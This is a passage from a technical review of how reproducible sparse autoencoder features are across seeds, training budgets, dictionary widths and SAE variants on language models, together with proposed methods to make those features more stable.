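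An average similarity also doesn't show how many features are stable. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that consistent features are attainable, and report an average matched similarity of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations. The average would also be 0.80 if 75% of features had a similarity of 0.95 and the rest had 0.35. Lim and colleagues found an average of 0.79 on one model where 64% of features were stable, so the optimistic and pessimistic reports may describe much the same dictionaries.

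### Movement within one run

The best direct evidence on how far features move comes from the start of training. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared a JumpReLU SAE's decoder columns with their random starting directions. The loss nearly levelled off before the columns had moved far. After 5% of training, explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most columns had barely turned. After 10%, explained variance was 0.82 and most columns still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 to their starting directions, an angle of about 37 degrees.

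A second experiment kept every decoder column at a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting value throughout training. For a BatchTopK SAE, this restriction lowered EV from 0.852 to 0.785 and the automated interpretability score from 0.90 to 0.88. We can therefore tell little from these scores about how far the features have moved, let alone whether they have stopped moving.

Early movement helps to explain why short runs disagree. Suppose two runs start a feature in directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, and both turn it toward the same direction $f$. In a high-dimensional space, the three directions are nearly perpendicular. If each column still has a similarity of $a$ to its start, then

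$$d_1 = a\,w_1 + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,f, \qquad d_2 = a\,w_2 + \sqrt{1-a^2}\,f, \qquad \cos(d_1, d_2) = 1 - a^2$$

With $a = 0.8$, the similarity between the runs is only 0.36, although both are learning the same feature. The similarity reaches 0.7 when $a$ falls to 0.55, by which point each column has turned by about 57 degrees.

Rising agreement between runs is indirect evidence that features are moving. If the angle between two matched features shrinks from 60 to 40 degrees, at least one must have turned by 10 degrees or more. Features may still be moving when agreement is level, because new matches can replace old ones and matched features can move together.

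The comparison by Ghosh and colleagues may come close to measuring how much features change direction during training. They show three matched pairs of features from their ReLU SAEs trained on 5 million and 500 million activations, and in two of the pairs the feature has the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely unless both runs started from the same weights. If they did, the poor match between small and large budgets mostly reflects this change in direction. However, the runs used different selections of activations, so they are not two checkpoints of a single run.

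No published study appears to follow the features of one SAE run between late checkpoints. Stecher and colleagues trained a new SAE at each checkpoint of a language model, so their results combine changes in the model with differences between SAEs. Lim and colleagues evaluated their runs at six points between 50 million and 1 billion tokens. They compared different runs with each other but did not compare each run with its own later checkpoints, which would take little compute.

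### Agreement between seeds in longer runs

The largest SAE that Paulo and Belrose tested had 131,000 features and used activations from a feedforward layer of Llama 3 8B. Only 30% of its features were shared between two random seeds. For a 32,000-feature SAE trained on 8 billion tokens with Pythia-160M, 42% were shared. When they compared nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap on Pythia.

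Gerasimov and colleagues measured the effect of training length over a much wider range. They used TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, 64 of them active, on layer 7 of GPT-2, and trained a separate set of SAEs for each budget from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share of features fell early and then levelled off near 8%, while the stable share kept rising with diminishing returns. At 1 billion tokens, 9.8% of features were unstable and 52.2% were stable, so training on ten times as much data reduced the unstable share by less than a fifth.

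A shortage of examples probably doesn't explain this plateau. Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, so one active at that rate would be active about 18 million times in a run of 10 billion tokens. Some are much rarer, and more data could still help those.

Lim and colleagues followed agreement on Pythia-70M, with 8,192 features and three seeds for each sparsity level. With 64 active features, 15% of labelled features were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after 1 billion. "Labelled" excludes features that had a match in only one of the two other runs, as well as rarely active ones. As a share of all features, 64% were stable at 1 billion tokens. The results at the end of training depended strongly on $k$:

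| Active features ($k$) | Dead features | Active at least 100 times in 1.31 million tokens | Stable, share of all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.2% | 97.3% | 64.2% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 89.4% | 55.7% |
| 256 | 69.3% | 21.4% | 3.4% |

With $k = 256$, the stable share stayed near zero throughout training. Dead features explain only part of this, because only about 16% of the live features were stable. The threshold doesn't explain the low share. When Lim and colleagues set a separate threshold for each $k$ from the similarities between randomly chosen features, at most 15% of features matched at $k = 256$, compared with 66–84% at the lower values of $k$.

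A likely cause is that 256 active features are too many for activations with 512 dimensions. With so many, an SAE can reconstruct each activation well from many different dictionaries. In Plascencia's experiment, overly dense codes reconstructed the data without recovering its features. Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement at higher $k$, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. More data can make runs agree only if the sparsity constraint favours one dictionary over the others.

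### Larger dictionaries

A wider SAE learns many of the same features as a smaller one and adds others. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on GPT-2. Many of the larger SAE's features closely resemble one in the smaller SAE, but 657 (43%) have low similarity to every feature in it. Some of these may result from differences between training runs rather than the extra width, since even SAEs of the same size learn somewhat different features.

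Whether wider SAEs are less reproducible depends on the model and the layer. On Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose found that overlap between seeds fell as the dictionary grew. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the width from 16,384 to 65,536 features, the share of unstable features fell from 21.9% to 8.8% on layer 4 of GPT-2. It rose from 6.2% to 46.8% on layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but only from 1.3% to 2.4% on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

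These comparisons probably mix the effects of width and incomplete training. Under the scaling trend that Gao and colleagues found on GPT-2, an SAE with four times as many features needs about 2.3 times as many tokens to converge, so a wider SAE trained on the same number of tokens is further from convergence when training stops. A fair test would train each width until its agreement levelled off.

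A growing dictionary might also never settle if it can keep dividing a curved surface into smaller patches. Neighbouring features would then become nearly parallel. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) looked for this pattern in Gemma Scope SAEs and found few such pairs. In some SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a similarity above 0.97, but the live ones were not typical features. Near-duplicates were more common in an image model, Inception-v1. Endless subdivision is thus not the main pattern in these language model SAEs at their present sizes.

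### Why some features never agree

More data guarantees that SAEs learn the same features only if all the best dictionaries have the same features and training finds one of them. Under these assumptions, Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the data grow, an SAE trained on a fixed random fraction of the data approaches the same features as one trained on all of it. Paulo and Belrose attribute disagreement to training not finding a best dictionary, since the loss has many local minima and different starting points can lead to different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues emphasize that the best dictionaries can differ, and argue that the data do not determine some features individually.

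Song and colleagues draw on a uniqueness theorem that seems to favour agreement. If two dictionaries reconstruct a suitable set of examples exactly, with at most $k$ active features each, and different sparse codes always give different activations, the dictionaries must be the same up to order and scale. The theorem supplies such a set, with

$$k\binom{n}{k}^2$$

examples. For $n = 16{,}384$ and $k = 64$, this is about $10^{363}$. Fewer examples may suffice, and in their small simulation TopK SAEs reached a similarity of about 0.97 to the true dictionary with 50,000 examples, although the formula gives 940,800. But real SAEs never reconstruct exactly, and exact reconstruction is essential to the theorem.

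Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial dataset to show how stable and unstable features can arise together. Each example is the sum of eight atoms from a set of 100 in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the atoms are ordinary directions, and the other 20 all lie in a single plane. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 ordinary atoms almost perfectly, and did so in nearly every run. The feature directions learned for the 20 atoms in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25, but the regions these features covered overlapped between runs much more than chance would explain.

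The intended explanation is that the data determine the plane but not which directions within it the SAE should use. Rotation within the plane cannot fully explain the result, however. If each SAE placed 20 random directions in the same plane, a feature in one SAE would be within 46 degrees of a feature in another more than 99% of the time. Many of the learned features must therefore point partly out of the plane. An SAE needs only a few directions to cover a plane, so the remaining features may be free to combine parts of the plane with other atoms.

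The data still contained the information about the individual atoms. For examples with exactly one active unstable feature, Gerasimov and colleagues added that feature's direction back to the reconstruction error and clustered the results. The cluster centres partly recovered the missing atoms. The method required knowing how many atoms to look for, and putting the recovered directions into the SAE did not improve its EV.

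In GPT-2, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. The main directions of one run's unstable features described another run's unstable features nearly as well as its own. A simple classifier could also recognize unstable features from their decoder columns, and it worked about as well on a different run. However, the comparison with the synthetic plane is loose. A random subspace with 500 of 768 dimensions would capture 65% of a vector's squared length on average, so much of the overlap would be expected by chance.

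To measure how much unstable features contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues switched features off without retraining the SAE. They removed four unstable features for every stable one, because the unstable features were active less often (0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%). Removing unstable features still changed EV and the language model's loss only slightly, while removing stable ones worsened both much more. Based on the average activation rates, about three of the 64 features active on a token are unstable.

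Unstable features mostly respond to the form of words. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features, which more often responded to phrases and constructions. Losing unstable features may matter little for work on a model's common behaviour, but a researcher who has found one interesting feature cannot rely on the average effect of the others.

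Stability also distinguishes trained language models from random ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although some features still scored high on interpretability. Agreement is therefore not just a side effect of how SAEs are trained.

**Crowded features agree more.** If seeds differ because they choose different directions in a shared region, one might expect the least agreement where a dictionary has many similar features. Lim and colleagues found the reverse. They measured crowding by a feature's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE, and the more crowded features were more likely to be stable. Crowding alone separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency. (AUROC is the chance that a random stable feature scores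 higher than a random unstable one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

Stable features and their best matches are evidently the same features. A defender of the subspace account could object that a crowded feature easily finds some partner above 0.7, even if it is a different feature. Lim and colleagues tested this by comparing when matched features are active. Stable features had a median correlation of 0.90 with their best matches, while the correlation with the second-best match was 0.03 or less. In the most crowded tenth of features, the correlation with the best match was 0.95.

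This evidence explains why crowded features count as stable, but it doesn't show what happens to unstable ones. Some unstable features could still be different mixtures of the same directions. A better test would be whether a group of unstable features in one run together predicts when a corresponding group in another run is active.

### Whether the order of the data matters

All three of the main seed studies gave every run the same activations in the same order, so their results measure only sensitivity to the starting weights. Lim and colleagues list this as a limitation and suspect that a shared order makes runs with different seeds easier to match. If they are right, SAEs trained by different teams agree even less than the published figures suggest.

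Existing comparisons that change the data change more than its order. Ghosh and colleagues varied how much of the stream each SAE received, and Peng and colleagues compared SAEs trained on different datasets. No published experiment appears to isolate the order of the stream, but the necessary runs are straightforward:

| Starting weights | Activations | Source of any disagreement |
|---|---|---|
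| Same | Same, in the same order | Rounding and other numerical noise |
| Same | Same, in a different order | The order |
| Same | Other documents from the same source | The choice of documents, and the order |
| Different | Same, in the same order | The starting weights |
| Different | Other documents from the same source | All of these together |

The features in the first three rows need no matching at the start, because feature 500 in one run begins as feature 500 in the other. If changing only the data order made runs disagree as much as changing the starting weights does, fixing the seed would not make an SAE reproducible. Another arm could replay a small stored set of activations instead of the stream to test whether reusing data makes features less reproducible.

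The same runs could measure drift. The researcher would keep the learning rate constant, since lowering it stops movement whether or not the features have settled, and save checkpoints at 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens. The intervals double because steps that shrink like $1/t$ can cover as long a path from 4 to 8 billion tokens as from 1 to 2 billion. For each live feature, the researcher would compare the decoder direction and the activations on a fixed set of text, because a feature could turn slightly while still responding to the same tokens, or keep its direction while its encoder changed.

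### Ways to make features more stable

**Choosing another sparsity method.** Some kinds of SAE agree more than others. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several on the same layer of GPT-2, including HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels:

| SAE | Active features | EV | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
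| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The L1 penalty gives the most stable features but the worst reconstruction. JumpReLU looks like a better compromise, since it matches the EV of TopK with a third as many unstable features, though it uses slightly more active features. This ranking may not hold everywhere, since TopK SAEs matched the true dictionary much better than ReLU SAEs in the simulation by Song and colleagues (0.97 against 0.63).

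Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features of SAEs from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 that reappeared most often. They initialized a new SAE with these features and trained it on only about 2 million tokens. The new SAE had almost the same EV as an ordinary one and far fewer unstable features. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to produce this improvement. The automated interpretability score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, but results on two tests of targeted interventions were slightly worse.

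This method has clearer supporting evidence than the other remedies, but it multiplies training compute by the number of source runs. Part of the gain comes from how the features were selected, because a dictionary made of recurring features is bound to agree with the runs that supplied them. A stricter test would build two pooled dictionaries from separate sets of runs and compare them. Some features became less reproducible again during the brief final training, which suggests that the reconstruction loss favours some unstable directions.

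Archetypal SAEs, designed by Thomas Fel and colleagues, tie each decoder direction to typical examples from the training data to give separate runs less freedom to differ. Fel and colleagues tested the design on image models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction with it on text. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) cite their own companion study and attribute the agreement between runs to their having started from the same clusters of data. If so, that agreement is weak evidence that independent runs converge.

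Gemma Scope has a similar problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that all the Gemma Scope SAEs started from the same random seed, so similar features in different layers may partly reflect the SAEs' shared starting weights.

Sophie Wang and co-authors proposed training an SAE with ordered features, so that the first few reconstruct the activation as well as possible on their own, as does each larger group that starts from the first feature. Fixing the order has little value in itself, because matching features between SAEs already allows for different orders, but it could help by favouring particular directions. In a plane where the data vary more along one axis than the other, any two perpendicular directions together reconstruct every point, but the best single direction is the axis with more variance. If the data vary equally in all directions, ordering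 doesn't favour any of them. Gerasimov and colleagues report that the method improves consistency, but they did not include it in their comparison.

**Weight regularization.** Jedryszek and Crook added a small penalty on the squared weights to TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The share of live features that met the strict standard for sharing rose from under 2% to about 35%, but the penalty also caused about 90% of the features to collapse. With 40 features active per input, 1,699 of 16,384 features remained. About 600 of these were shared, compared with fewer than 330 without the penalty, so most of the percentage increase comes from removing features that were not shared.

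Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE of that size for comparison. Their baseline also showed unusually little agreement. Lim and colleagues found 64% of features stable in the same layer of the same model. They used a smaller dictionary and a looser standard, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Jedryszek and Crook's baseline had not settled.

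**Tying the encoder to the decoder.** Brzozowski and Chung proposed a constraint that adds no setting to tune. If $a_i$ is a freely trained vector and $d_i$ the decoder column, the encoder row is

$$w_i = a_i + \frac{1 - a_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}\, d_i$$

so that $w_i \cdot d_i = 1$ for every feature. If a feature is active alone, its encoder then recovers the right coefficient from its own direction, apart from offsets. The constraint increased similarity between seeds throughout training, reduced dead features to near zero and generally improved reconstruction. The stability experiments used 50 million tokens, the budget at which only 15% of labelled features were stable in the study by Lim and colleagues. The method may therefore help features settle sooner without changing how many eventually agree.

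A researcher with only one SAE can also try to predict which features would reappear. Lim and colleagues combined crowding with five other statistics from a single run, including average activation strength and contribution to reconstruction, and reached an AUROC of 0.869. A predictor fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 when they rescaled the statistics to that model, but 0.414, worse than guessing, without rescaling. Predictors also transferred poorly between training lengths. One fitted at 50 million tokens scored 0.697 at 1 billion, so the predictor should be fitted on SAEs trained for about as long as the one under study.
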